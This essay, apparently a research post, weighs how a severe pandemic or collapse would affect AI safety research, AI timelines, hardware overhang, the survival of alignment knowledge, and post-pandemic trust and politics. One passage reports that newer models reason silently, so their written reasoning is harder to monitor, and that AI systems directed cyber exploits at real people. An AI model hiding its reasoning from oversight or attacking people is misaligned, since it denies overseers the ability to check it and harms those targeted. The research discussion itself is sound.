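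Some kinds of safety research have very few people. About 120 of those on McAleese's list work for groups that specialise in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The groups still active in theory and in "agent foundations", the mathematics of systems that pursue goals, have 12 people between them. Their work best fits the serial-time argument. If a pandemic killed 30% of people at random, the chance of all 12 surviving would be about 1 in 70.

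Most safety researchers live in or near San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, according to *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*. Older authorship data fit this. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found that 40% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors, 19% had European authors and 12% had Chinese authors. It defined safety broadly, including topics such as algorithmic fairness, and left out articles published only in Chinese. Chinese authors were still less common in safety research than in AI research as a whole.

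So the effect on safety research could depend on where the pandemic was worst. An outbreak that hit San Francisco hard would slow capability and safety work together, because leading AI companies are there too. But a pandemic that hit the United States and Britain and largely spared China would destroy much of the safety field while leaving a large AI industry intact. Conversely, if the disease closed Taiwan's chip plants and killed few people in California, it would slow capability work much more than safety work, since many safety researchers can do without next year's chips.

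Safety research groups outside the AI companies are financially vulnerable because they rely heavily on one foundation. Since 2019, 120 safety papers at the main conferences have acknowledged Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), while ten have acknowledged the next most common philanthropic funder. If the foundation lost much of its wealth in a stock market crash, or moved its grants to famine relief, many independent researchers would have to find other work.

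In theory, the field could quickly replace the people it lost. Its training programmes expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people McAleese counted in the whole field. But organisations are already short of experienced researchers to supervise them, and a pandemic would worsen that shortage.

### Why growth matters more than deaths

The calculation with a field of constant size leaves out growth. McAleese's figures show technical safety staff growing by 21% a year. If that continued for ten years, the field would end up nearly seven times as large and would have done the equivalent of about 30 years' work at today's pace. If a pandemic stopped that growth, the field would lose far more work from the halt in growth than from the deaths.

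The table shows how many years' worth of safety work people would do before transformative AI arrived, for several rates of growth after the pandemic. Without a pandemic, they would do 30 years' worth.

| Growth of the safety field per year | Severe pandemic: 5% die, AI comes 6 months late | Extreme pandemic: 30% die, AI comes 4 years late |
|---|---|---|
| 21%, as before | 32 | 49 |
| 15% | 23 | 30 |
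| 10% | 17 | 21 |
| None | 10 | 10 |

After an extreme pandemic, the safety field would break even if it kept growing by about 15% a year. After a severe one, it would need about 20%, because the delay is too short to make up for much. Even a single year without growth would leave it with about 26 years' worth of work instead of 30. A severe pandemic would very likely cause such a year, so the field probably wouldn't break even. After an extreme pandemic it could, but only if people kept joining a small research field at nearly the old rate while a third of the population in their countries died, which seems optimistic.

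These figures weight every researcher and every year equally and leave out AI's growing share of research. As AI does more of the safety work, the number of safety researchers matters less, and their access to chips and good models matters more.

### What the work needs

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a full account of how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that new models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who read only what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems,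 so the team wants monitors that inspect the model's internal activity. The team also investigates real incidents, including cyber exploits that AI systems directed at real people and computers.

This kind of research depends on frontier models, the most capable in existence. Researchers studying a model from 2023 could have guessed that later models would reason silently, but they could not have measured it. Researchers also need access to a model's internals, which for most leading models means working at or with the company that developed them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar shift a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025). Part of the field has therefore become more dependent on a steady supply of new models.

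Other research needs much less hardware. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved version of a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. They released the code and a demonstration on a downloadable model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on a single large data-centre chip. A university with power and a few working machines could continue this kind of research for years even if nobody made new chips.

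Theorists need even less equipment. Policy researchers don't need chips either, but they need officials with time to listen, and most officials would have more urgent problems for several years after an extreme pandemic.

### Whether early preparation is worth much

In work for GiveWell, Beckstead argued that preparation gets easier as AI draws near. If so, a year of safety work accomplishes less when AI is further away, and a delay would contribute less to safety than its length suggests.

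The field's history gives him some support. The 2013 debate centered largely on a theory of stable goals, whereas a pressing problem in 2026 is silent reasoning in language models, which hardly anyone could have worked on then. McAleese's lists show Yudkowsky's institute ending its technical research in 2024 and starting as an advocacy group the same year. This suggests that early work is easy to misdirect. A believer in the serial-time argument could answer that the theory was the right thing to work on but needed more years than were left.

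How much a delay helps safety research depends largely on when it comes. Suppose a pandemic strikes when transformative AI is ten years away and halts progress for four. Researchers spend those four years working with models that are still ten years of progress short of the dangerous ones. If a year of that work is as useful as three months of work just before transformative AI arrives, the delay is worth only one year of such late work. But if the pandemic strikes when transformative AI is two years away, researchers spend the delay working with models that are already close to the dangerous ones, and the time is worth nearly its full length.

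So Beckstead's point is a strong objection to an early delay but a weak one to a late delay. He was writing about preparation "decades prior", which no longer applies if transformative AI is a few years off. But a late pandemic would probably also cause a shorter delay.

### Hardware overhang

If safety researchers learn most in the final stretch before transformative AI, a pandemic could do harm by shortening that stretch, even if it also delayed its start. This is the worry about hardware overhang. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses the term in *Hardware overhang* for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone develops the software. Many such systems would then probably exist soon after the first. People now use the term more widely, for any unused computing power or known methods that would let capability jump when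 development resumed.

AI capabilities might jump when development resumed after a pandemic. During the pandemic, AI companies would stop their large training runs because investors had pulled out and half the staff were at home. Their chips would stay in the data centres, the weights (trained parameters) of downloadable models would stay on thousands of disks around the world, and anyone could still read the published methods. Some researchers would go on finding cheaper ways to train models. When funding returned, a developer could start from the best surviving model, apply several years of new methods at once, and train on the idle chips. Safety researchers would then have a few months to study changes that would otherwise have been spread over years. A developer who started from downloaded weights would also get the model without the monitoring that a large company would have had in place.

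By a rough calculation, this jump might be about fivefold. Suppose better methods normally triple what developers get out of a chip each year. With 30% of researchers dead and progress 23% slower, two years of research would still multiply that output by about five. Developers who had done no large training runs in that time could then train a model with five times the effective computing power on the same chips. At the pre-pandemic pace, when the supply of chips was also doubling every seven months, a fivefold increase took only about nine months, so a sudden jump of this size would be unwelcome but not explosive.

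Most of the debate about overhangs concerns deliberate pauses. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay, points out that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if capability rebounds so quickly that researchers end up with less time to study advanced models than if nobody had paused. It argues that such a rebound is unlikely because a pause would reduce demand for chips, so manufacturers would invest less in new factories and designs, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would need time to rebuild all of that, and some steps would have to wait for others. If the final stretch before transformative AI would have lasted only a couple of years without a pause, developers would have to use up the overhang within months for safety researchers to lose much time.

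One commenter answered with a calculation for a three-year pause. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would release three new generations of graphics card, each four times as good as the last, a 64-fold improvement overall. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and companies' growing willingness to spend would contribute a factor of 8. Multiplied together, these would make the largest training run after the pause about 32,000 times the size of the largest one before it.

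That number is much too high. Nvidia releases a new generation of graphics cards about every two years, so a three-year pause would probably include one or two. With one new generation, and algorithms improving as much as chips, the factor is 128. Most of that growth would also have happened without a pause. The calculation shows how sudden the change would be when the pause ended, but not that AI would get ahead of schedule.

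The commenter's better point was that companies training the largest models aren't the only source of demand for chips. People would still use existing models and play video games, so chipmakers would have reason to keep improving their products. Another commenter thought the disagreement depended on what kind of pause people meant. He thought the essay's argument works if nearly all AI research stops, but that about 90% of the overhang problem remains if only the largest training runs stop.

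A pandemic would be more like a general stop, since it would hit researchers, investors and chip plants together. After an extreme pandemic, the chip plants might recover last, so developers would have no large stock of new chips to use. A severe pandemic is more likely to create such an overhang. If investors panicked while the plants kept running, chips could pile up for a year, though that surplus would be modest.

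The historical evidence on overhang is inconclusive. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for overhang in technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines. It found no clear example, according to PulseAugur's *AI safety researchers debate hardware overhang risk from paused development*. A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that AI may be unusual because research on the technology itself holds back most technologies, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reply about a deliberate pause, but it is weak for a pandemic that closed the chip plants, since computing power might then stop getting cheaper.

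A pandemic would be worse than an agreed pause in one respect, because it wouldn't create a rule limiting training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that an overhang doesn't matter as long as such a rule is stable and nobody can evade it. Governments that had agreed on a pause could keep the rule and relax it slowly. After a pandemic, unless someone made such a rule, whichever country recovered first could use the whole overhang.

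### What would survive a collapse

MacAskill argued in his draft essay that a society rebuilding after a collapse would start with almost none of today's alignment knowledge unless people made a special effort to save it. He was writing about a collapse after superintelligence arrived, but his reasons apply equally to an earlier one.

Most alignment research exists as digital files. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away without power, so ordinary ones may start to lose data after a few years. Hard drives keep it longer, but after decades of disuse they often need work in a clean room before they can spin safely. Survivors with an intact drive would still need a working computer to read it, and computers also decay as capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. To run an old model, they would also need the right drivers, operating system and software libraries.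 The code-hosting company GitHub has put copies of its users' code on film that should last 500 to 1,000 years, and engineers are experimenting with storage in glass and DNA. MacAskill doubts that a collapsed society would have the equipment to read such media.

Researchers also know things they haven't written down, such as which training tricks worked, what failed, and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. MacAskill contrasts this knowledge with the practical skills in Rodriguez's work on collapse, such as small-scale farming, which would survive because so many people know how to do it. A collapse that killed 90% of people would leave about 60 of McAleese's 600 technical researchers, and one that killed 99% would leave six. If the recovery took a century, the survivors would have to pass on what they knew through generations of students, most of whom would never have used a computer.

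Several commenters thought MacAskill was too pessimistic. One pointed out that no single drive has to last, because people can copy a few gigabytes of papers to a new drive for almost nothing. This seems right as long as somebody can still make drives and computers. Copying would save the research after an extreme pandemic, and probably after a short collapse, but if a society went 80 years without electronics, the old drives would fail before anyone could copy them.

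Another commenter thought the most important ideas in AI would fit in a small book, though readers would have to do a lot of tedious work to turn them into working systems. Books are cheap and can be read without a machine. MacAskill suggested putting key alignment ideas on acid-free paper, microfilm or etched metal. When someone asked about printing and storing safety papers, he said it might have very high value for its cost. A third person had already made a downloadable archive but had not updated it for a couple of years.

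Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at Forethought, added that people would try hard to get the old knowledge back. Historians would be fascinated by a more advanced civilisation that had collapsed. Investors and scientists would have an even stronger motive, since many of today's richest people got rich by seeing early which technologies would matter, and their successors could learn this from the old records. By the time the new society was close to advanced AI, it would also have the tools to recover data from damaged drives.

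Putz's argument is persuasive, but it applies at least as well to AI capabilities. He noted that people who knew deep learning had worked might invest in it earlier, and that AI might then progress faster than it does now. The chips of the 2020s would have stopped working long before then, so the faster progress would come from known methods rather than leftover hardware.

For that reason, one commenter objected to MacAskill's framing, which described a range from keeping alignment knowledge to losing nearly all of it. The commenter thought the important quantity was the difference between how much AI knowledge and how much alignment knowledge people lost. On this view, the worst outcome would be to keep the instructions for building powerful AI and lose everything about making it safe.

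That outcome is quite plausible, because there are far more copies of capability knowledge than of safety knowledge. Suppose each copy of an idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving a collapse in readable form. An idea with 10,000 copies is almost certain to survive, while an idea with 100 copies has a chance of about 10%. The basic methods of deep learning are in textbooks worldwide, whereas many safety results are in a few papers and a few people's heads. On the same assumptions, printing 5,000 copies of a short alignment book and scattering them widely would raise its chance of survival above 99%. The real chance would be lower if the copies were in the same few cities.

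The commenter later wondered whether it might be better for survivors to keep the capability knowledge after all. If a lack of computing power held AI back, people who already understood how the systems worked could do useful alignment research while they waited for enough chips. Peter Salib's suggestion that a society might rediscover alignment methods along with capability also supports this view.

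The amount of safety work still to be done also makes losing today's research look less decisive. At 21% growth a year, all the technical safety field's work to date equals only about five years of work at today's pace. Without a collapse, continued growth would add another 30 years' worth over the next ten years. To be as well prepared when it reached dangerous AI, a rebuilt society would need about 35 years' worth of work, and inheriting all of today's research would save it only five. The early ideas may be worth more than their share, since later work builds on them. But the survivors' descendants would still have to do most of the work, and they would have to decide to do it before they had the chips to build dangerous AI.

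## What past pandemics did to trust, democracy and conflict

Beckstead, Tomasik and MacAskill all expect a catastrophe to make people more hostile or less trusting, but none of them offers much historical evidence. Economists and political scientists have looked for such effects after the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and Covid-19. They found some, but also several in the opposite direction.

### Workers and lords after the Black Death

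The Black Death made peasants so scarce that one who ran away from his lord could find better terms elsewhere. In western Europe, wages stayed higher for about 250 years and serfdom declined. Serfdom tied peasants to a lord's land and obliged them to work it, and lords in much of eastern Europe tightened it. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, by Koyama, Johnson and Jedwab, concludes that incomes rose after the initial disruption but stayed high only in some parts of Europe.

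Even in the west, governments first tried repression. In 1349, with the plague still spreading, the English crown ordered labourers to accept their old wages, and Parliament passed a further law in 1351. Serfdom in England took more than a century to fade. If an extreme pandemic delayed transformative AI by only about four years, people would settle who controlled AI while governments were still repressive, long before people gained any freedom.

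One explanation for the split between east and west is that a mild plague strengthens serfdom, while a very deadly one ends it. Lords could keep wages down only if they all refused to hire each other's runaways. A lord gained little by breaking that agreement unless many workers had died, in which case taking in a few runaways could save a harvest that would otherwise rot. The agreement then collapsed, and guarding every remaining peasant became too expensive.

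Germany is a good place to test the theory because the plague devastated much of the west and south-west but largely spared many eastern towns, and no central government imposed the same institutions everywhere. Political scientists gave each area a plague score based on death rates in surrounding towns, with nearer towns counting more. They compared these scores with later politics, allowing for differences such as distance from ports and how urban the area was in 1300.

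Among 325 towns, those with higher scores were more likely to introduce local elections between 1300 and 1500, though usually only men with property could vote. This link is weaker in some versions of the analysis. In 1871, the Conservative Party, which opposed popular democracy, did 11 to 14 percentage points worse where the score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average). The Nazi Party, which won 37% of the national vote in July 1932, did 3 to 9 points worse in that election for the same difference in score.

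It is hard to be confident about a cause that acted almost 600 years before its supposed effect. The results survive controls for religion and for Prussian rule, but eastern and western Germany differed in many other ways that could explain them. Dittmar and Bosshart's *Political Competition and Economic Divergence* puts more weight on one of these, the greater number of rulers competing for power in the west. Eastern and western German cities had similar economies before the plague. After it, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the west, and local self-government advanced only in the west.

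If the political outcome depends on the number of deaths, an extreme future pandemic might weaken ruling groups, while a severe one might strengthen them. If it depends on the institutions a country already had, a pandemic of either size would widen the political differences between free and unfree countries. The German evidence can't show which explanation is right, because the deaths and the political competition were both concentrated in the west.

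Either way, the benefits for workers depended on lords having no substitute for them. An employer or government with capable AI would have a substitute. If a pandemic struck when AI could already do much of the work, survivors might gain little bargaining power from being scarce, while AI's owners might gain a good deal. The workers' gains, the most hopeful political result of the Black Death, are therefore among its least likely effects to recur.

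### Whom people blamed

During the Black Death, Christians accused Jews of poisoning wells, tortured some into confessing, and massacred Jewish communities across Europe. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions*, studied the 124 western European cities that had a Jewish community in 1347 and a known plague death rate. About half of all cities with a Jewish community persecuted it, but cities with higher death rates were less likely to do so.

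Jedwab and colleagues think that disaster made people look for someone to blame, but that it also made survivors need the services Jews provided. High mortality protected Jews more in cities where they lent money or served traders. It protected them less near places where people had previously accused Jews of ritual murder, and in cities that the plague first reached around Easter, when Christians were more inclined to blame Jews for the death of Jesus.

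Alternatively, the worst-hit cities may have had too few healthy people left to organise a massacre. The stronger protection where Jews had important economic roles counts against this, since a shortage of healthy attackers would have protected them whatever their role. Timing raises a more serious doubt, because townspeople in Strasbourg killed hundreds of Jews in February 1349, when rumours had reached the city but the plague had not. Deaths in the city therefore can't explain the massacre.

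Jedwab and colleagues cite other research that links the medieval massacres to violence against Jews in the twentieth century. If hard-hit places persecuted Jews less, and so passed on less antisemitism, that could explain part of their lower Nazi vote without any change in wages or serfdom.

In the next pandemic, a government might accuse a rival state of creating or releasing the pathogen. Covid-19 led to a milder dispute of this kind. In April 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of the virus, and China soon put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Australians with an unfavourable view of China rose by 24 points in a year, to 81%, though the trade dispute probably caused some of the rise. Economic dependence might restrain rivals, as it restrained some medieval cities, but a pandemic that broke up world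 trade would remove much of that restraint.

### Trust after the 1918 influenza

Nobody ran surveys on trust in 1918, so *Epidemics and Trust*, by Aassve, Alfani and colleagues, studies the descendants of people who emigrated to the United States, since children partly inherit their parents' attitudes. It uses a large American survey that asked people between 1978 and 2018 whether most others can be trusted. The paper groups the answers by which of 18 countries the respondents' ancestors came from and whether those ancestors probably emigrated before or after 1918. It then tests whether the drop in trust from the earlier group to the later one was larger when the home country had lost more people to influenza.

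Each additional death per 1,000 people reduced the share of trusting descendants by 1.4 percentage points, or 7 points for a country that lost 0.5% of its population. Countries with high and low death rates had not been diverging in trust before the pandemic.

If the effect is real, it lasted for generations, so it would outlast almost any delay to AI except the one a collapse would cause. But the evidence is thin. The main comparison uses 18 countries at two points in time, and emigrants may not resemble the people who stayed. The study also had to use respondents' birth dates to infer when their families emigrated, although changing the cut-off by up to 15 years made little difference. It allows for changes in the number of immigrants from each country, but the American immigration quotas of the 1920s may also have changed what kind of people came.

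The fall in trust was larger, at 2.2 points per death per 1,000, among descendants of people from countries that had stayed neutral in the First World War. Aassve and colleagues suggest that uncensored newspapers there let people see how bad the pandemic was. They also suggest that open and accurate reporting might limit the damage to trust in future. They couldn't test that idea, and the larger fall among these descendants seems to count against it.

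Covid-19 allows a rough check of the 1918 estimate. It killed about 3.5 in every 1,000 Americans, which by that estimate should have lowered trust by about 5 points. But Pew found that 34% of Americans said most people can be trusted in both 2018 and 2023–24. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 1918 influenza killed much younger people and overwhelmed hospitals that had lost staff to the war. It still suggests that pandemics don't reliably make people distrust one another. Thoresen, Blix and colleagues (2021) note in *Trusting Others During a Pandemic* that a crisis often strengthens people's sense of community.

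Trust in institutions can change separately from trust in other people. Aassve and colleagues cite research suggesting that effective efforts to contain Ebola in West Africa may have raised trust in government but did not strongly affect trust between people. In the United States, the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 76% in October 2024, according to Pew. A loss of confidence in scientists could matter more for AI safety than a general decline in trust, because the public and politicians have to rely on researchers' warnings about systems that few of them can examine.

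### How Germans voted after the influenza

Germany held its first election as a republic in January 1919, weeks after the deadliest wave of influenza, and by 1933 it was a dictatorship. Blickle (2020), in *Pandemics Change Cities*, found that German cities with more influenza deaths spent less per person over the following decade, especially on services for the young, and voted more for extremist parties in 1932 and 1933. Both patterns held after Blickle controlled for wages, unemployment and wartime changes in population. Blickle conjectures that the pandemic had changed society in lasting ways.

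Bauernschuster, Blum and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic in Weimar Germany*, reached a very different conclusion. They followed all 362 German constituencies through 14 elections from 1893 to 1933. Before the war, left-wing voting had followed similar trends in the constituencies that influenza would later hit hard and those it would largely spare. In 1919, the hard-hit constituencies moved left and stayed there. The left's vote share rose 2.1 percentage points more in a constituency at the 75th percentile of influenza deaths than in one at the 25th.

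The Social Democrats gained votes, mostly at the expense of the right. Right-leaning liberals also did better, while the Communists lost votes and antisemitic parties gained none. Bauernschuster and colleagues think voters had come to see health as the government's job and rewarded the parties known for caring about it.

This study is more convincing than Blickle's. Its death rates cover smaller areas, as Bauernschuster and colleagues point out, and it can show when the voting changed. Its main weakness is that it estimates influenza deaths in each constituency from all deaths above the normal number, after removing military deaths. A check using causes of death in 180 cities supports the method, because only deaths from respiratory disease predicted the shift to the left. Germany also went through defeat, revolution and the introduction of votes for women between the 1912 and 1919 elections,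 but controlling for the size of the female electorate and for military deaths hardly changed the result.

*A lesson from history?* finds that Nazi support rose more between 1930 and 1933 where general death rates were rising. An extra 10 deaths per 1,000 people was associated with a gain of 6.5 percentage points. An increase that large would nearly have doubled Germany's death rate of around 11 per 1,000. A more realistic increase of 0.5 per 1,000 would imply a gain of only about a third of a point. The Depression could have caused both the rise in deaths and the rise in Nazi support.

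Even a shift towards moderate parties can end badly. Bauernschuster and colleagues cite other research finding that influenza deaths in Italy raised the Socialist vote, and that fear of socialism then helped bring the Fascists to power. In the United States, some studies find that voters mildly punished incumbents, and others find almost no effect. Germany and the United States each lost about 0.5% of their population, so these studies show how a fairly small loss affects an election, but not how people vote when many of their colleagues and relatives have died.

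### Emergency powers during Covid-19

Covid-19 gave governments a good reason to restrict people's freedom, and some restricted it much more than the disease required. *Pandemic Backsliding* (2020) is part of a series in which the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that measures democracy, scores countries on seven kinds of violation, including abusive policing, limits on the media and emergency measures with no end date.

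Most democracies had committed no violations of democratic standards, or only minor ones, by mid-2020, according to a summary of V-Dem's findings by CSRF, an aid advisory body in South Sudan. V-Dem had concerns about 89 countries, most of which were already autocratic. The New Statesman (2021) reported that by the end of the year, two in three countries had committed worrying violations, including nearly half of the democracies. But governments' later measures followed democratic standards more closely than those of the first wave.

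V-Dem found no relationship between violations and Covid-19 death rates, according to Democracy Digest's *Excessive use of emergency powers and limitations of media freedoms have raised concerns*. So there is little sign that the violations saved lives, although governments that restrict the media may also undercount deaths.

V-Dem's pandemic data end in June 2021 and don't measure how democratic a country is overall. In July 2020, the V-Dem Institute listed El Salvador, Hungary, India, the Philippines, Serbia, Sri Lanka and Uganda as the countries most at risk, and what happened in them later is mixed. Hungary's government ended its Covid-19 emergency in 2022 but declared a new one over the war in Ukraine, which preserved its power to rule by decree. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, used a separate emergency over gang violence to suspend rights for years. In Sri Lanka, by contrast,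 mass protests drove the president from office in 2022, and in 2024 voters elected a president from outside the traditional ruling parties.

El Salvador also shows how hard it is to attribute a loss of democracy to a pandemic. Bukele marched soldiers into parliament in February 2020, before the country had a confirmed case. The Pandemic Backsliding Project cites a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, in which Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Part of that link probably exists because leaders who already want more power have a reason to declare emergencies.

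Still, emergency powers are one of the most direct ways a pandemic could affect AI. A government that already ruled by decree could take over data centres or force developers to work for the military without asking parliament. It could also halt a dangerous training run quickly. Its choice would depend on what it feared most, which after a pandemic would probably not be AI.

### Whether disease makes people authoritarian

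According to one psychological theory, societies where infectious disease is common may come to value obedience and conformity, because following traditional rules and avoiding strangers may protect people from infection. *Pathogens and Politics* (2013), by Damian Murray, Mark Schaller and Peter Suedfeld, tested this theory and found that countries with more disease had more authoritarian governments, and that their people scored higher on measures of authoritarian personality.

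Murray and colleagues also examined small traditional societies, where modern state institutions could not explain the pattern. Disease again predicted authoritarian rule, even after they allowed for other threats. Famine also predicted it, and a pandemic that disrupted farming and transport could cause hunger.

Critics doubt that disease is the cause, because countries with a lot of infectious disease also tend to be poor and have weak governments. Daniel Hruschka and Joseph Henrich re-examined a related claim, that disease makes people favour their family and their own group, and found that government effectiveness explained the pattern better. Another explanation is colonial history. Where disease killed many European settlers, colonial powers tended to set up institutions for extracting wealth, and these often survived independence. Disease could then have led to authoritarian government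 without changing anyone's personality.

Even if the theory is right, it concerns diseases that people live with for generations. A single pandemic might end before people formed habits of obedience. A pathogen that kept returning, as plague did for centuries after 1348, would fit the theory better.

### Epidemics and war

Tomasik's argument that catastrophes lead to AI races works only if catastrophes make war, or the fear of it, more likely. There is only weak evidence that epidemics do this for wars between countries. England and France agreed a truce in 1347 and extended it while the plague spread. Major campaigns resumed in 1355, and the Hundred Years' War continued for another century. The plague seems to have interrupted the war without removing its causes.

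The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Do Pandemics Promote Peace?* (2020) that pandemics make war less likely. Leaders tend to start wars when they are confident of winning, and a pandemic that weakens every army makes them all less confident. His argument works best when the disease affects all sides about equally, because a country that recovered a year before its rival might be tempted to attack. Covid-19 did not prevent war in 2020, when Azerbaijan and Armenia fought over Nagorno-Karabakh and a civil war began in Ethiopia, though both conflicts had older causes.

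Long-run population data give some support to Posen's conclusion. In *Population and Conflict* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Leopoldo Fergusson and Simon Johnson studied the spread of new medicines from the 1940s onward. Countries where the medicines most reduced deaths from infectious disease had faster population growth and, over the next 40 years, more social conflict. Fewer people might therefore mean less fighting over land and other resources. But a gradual rise in population is very different from a sudden fall, and today's leading powers compete much more over technology and influence than over farmland.

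Epidemics seem more likely to cause violence within countries than between them. In 2014, during the West African Ebola epidemic, villagers in Guinea killed eight members of a health team, and residents of a quarantined district in Liberia clashed with soldiers. Ada González-Torres and Elena Esposito found more civil violence in parts of West Africa where Ebola had spread. The largest revolts after the Black Death came much later. English peasants rose in 1381, more than 30 years after the plague arrived, over new taxes as well as wage laws and serfdom. Unrest like this could lead to harsher government or delay AI further, but it is a different danger from an arms race between great powers.

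### From small losses to large ones

No industrial society has lost more than a few per cent of its people to disease in a short time. A severe pandemic would kill ten times the share of the population that Germany lost in 1918, and an extreme one would kill 60 times that share. The effects can't simply grow in proportion to the death toll. At 1.4 percentage points per death per 1,000 people, a severe pandemic would cut the share of trusting people by 70 points, but only about a third of Americans say they trust most people.

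The effects may reverse as the death toll rises, as they seem to have done for serfs and for Jewish communities during the Black Death. A severe pandemic might be large enough to justify emergency rule and accusations between rivals, but too small to make rulers depend more on their people. Severe pandemics are therefore a particular worry, especially as they would give AI safety little extra time.

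The Black Death, the closest match for an extreme pandemic, struck societies that had no mass media, nuclear weapons or modern police. Plague also kept coming back, which held the population down and helped keep wages high. After a single pandemic, the population might recover within a few generations, and workers could lose any bargaining power they had gained.

An engineered pandemic would differ even more from these precedents. It could have a real culprit, unlike the Black Death, which survivors blamed on imagined poisoners. Governments have reacted far more violently to deliberate killing than to disease. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and the United States was at war in Afghanistan within a month.

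## Whether a civilisation rebuilt after collapse would do better

If a collapse delayed AI by about a century, the outcome would depend on whether people could rebuild civilisation and on who those people were.

### Whether enough people would survive

Rodriguez considered catastrophes that kill 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people, and thought extinction within a generation unlikely after any of them. Survivors would at first live on food already in shops and warehouses, which might last one to ten years. In that time they could learn to farm, fish or hunt. Many would already know how to farm, since one to two billion people are subsistence farmers. If a pandemic killed nine in ten of them, 100 to 200 million would be left.

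Rodriguez's 90% case also includes wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter. A pandemic would leave roads, fields and the climate as they were, so its survivors should do better.

A population can recover from as few as 100 to 1,000 people, which makes extinction unlikely. Suppose a catastrophe leaves 8 million survivors in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

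The calculation assumes that what happens to one group doesn't affect the others. That is less plausible for a pandemic than for a drought, because the same pathogen could come back and strike many groups. Distance would protect some groups, but survivors who avoided strangers for fear of infection might stay in groups too small to last. Rodriguez calls the work a first step, and spent only five to ten hours on how people would manage without modern food, water and power.

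### Whether industry would return

In a draft from 2019–20, Rodriguez asked whether the survivors' descendants would ever regain modern technology. The draft starts from the pessimistic assumption that they have lost both industry and farming. Farming would probably return quickly, because people invented it independently in several regions once the climate had settled after the last ice age.

Industrialisation has started independently only once, in Britain. This may be because it needs rare conditions, or because it spread so fast that no other society had time to industrialise on its own. Some historians think that ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close, while others think both lacked something that Britain had, such as a culture that rewarded invention.

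Rodriguez guessed that a farming society starting from nothing would take about 10,000 years on average to industrialise. The remains of today's civilisation would change that time, and the draft estimates by how much.

| What survivors would inherit | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but many leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and objects | 1.1 to 2 times |
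| Basic medicine, and so faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All of these multiplied together | 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by the combined figure gives a recovery time of roughly 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrial revolution was a great stroke of luck, the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years. Both ranges assume that survivors restart from hunting and gathering. The 800 million survivors of a pandemic that killed 90% of people would probably keep farming, metalworking and some electricity, so 30 to 300 years is more plausible for them.

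Institutions account for most of the estimated speed-up, and Rodriguez calls their contribution very speculative. Without it, the estimated recovery time rises from 100–3,700 years to about 1,100–18,000 years. Anyone who expects a fast recovery is therefore assuming that much of today's science, law and government survives.

Rodriguez estimated the odds of recovery by comparing these times with the rate at which natural disasters might wipe out humanity. If the yearly risk is 1 in 870,000, a figure based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, the odds are between 97% and 99.99%. If the risk is 1 in 87,000, a figure based on our own species alone, a 33,000-year recovery would succeed about 68% of the time.

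The calculation also counts only natural extinction as failure, leaving out a society that survives but stays poor permanently. When posting the draft in 2022, Rodriguez thought such stagnation somewhat more likely than before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming much harder for a very long time. The draft also lists ways it might be wrong, including that vital skills may be impossible to learn from books and that less of today's culture may last than it assumes.

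MacAskill's estimate of well over 95% is similar, but it is not independent support, because he advised Rodriguez on the project.

A pandemic would leave most of the world's 2.6 million libraries standing, and those books would give survivors an advantage over people in earlier dark ages. But people can lose a skill even when examples of it survive. Builders largely gave up concrete after Rome fell and did not master it again until 1824, although the Pantheon was still there to study. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils learn a craft slightly worse than their teacher knew it, and a small group has few exceptional pupils to make up for that.

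### Fuel and metals

A common objection is that today's civilisation has already used the easiest coal, oil and ores. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding technology and supervised Rodriguez's research, agreed about oil in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, but said that plenty of coal still lies near the surface, in China and Russia for example. Rodriguez points to a single American surface mine that produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850.

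Metals should be less of a problem, because using them doesn't destroy them. Dartnell thinks survivors could smelt a skyscraper's rusted frame a thousand years later, much as they would ore. Sulphur, which chemists need for fertiliser and acids, would be harder to get than it was the first time, because people have emptied most of the easy volcanic deposits. Survivors would have to extract it from pyrite, which takes more chemistry. Rodriguez thinks phosphate for fertiliser should last several more centuries.

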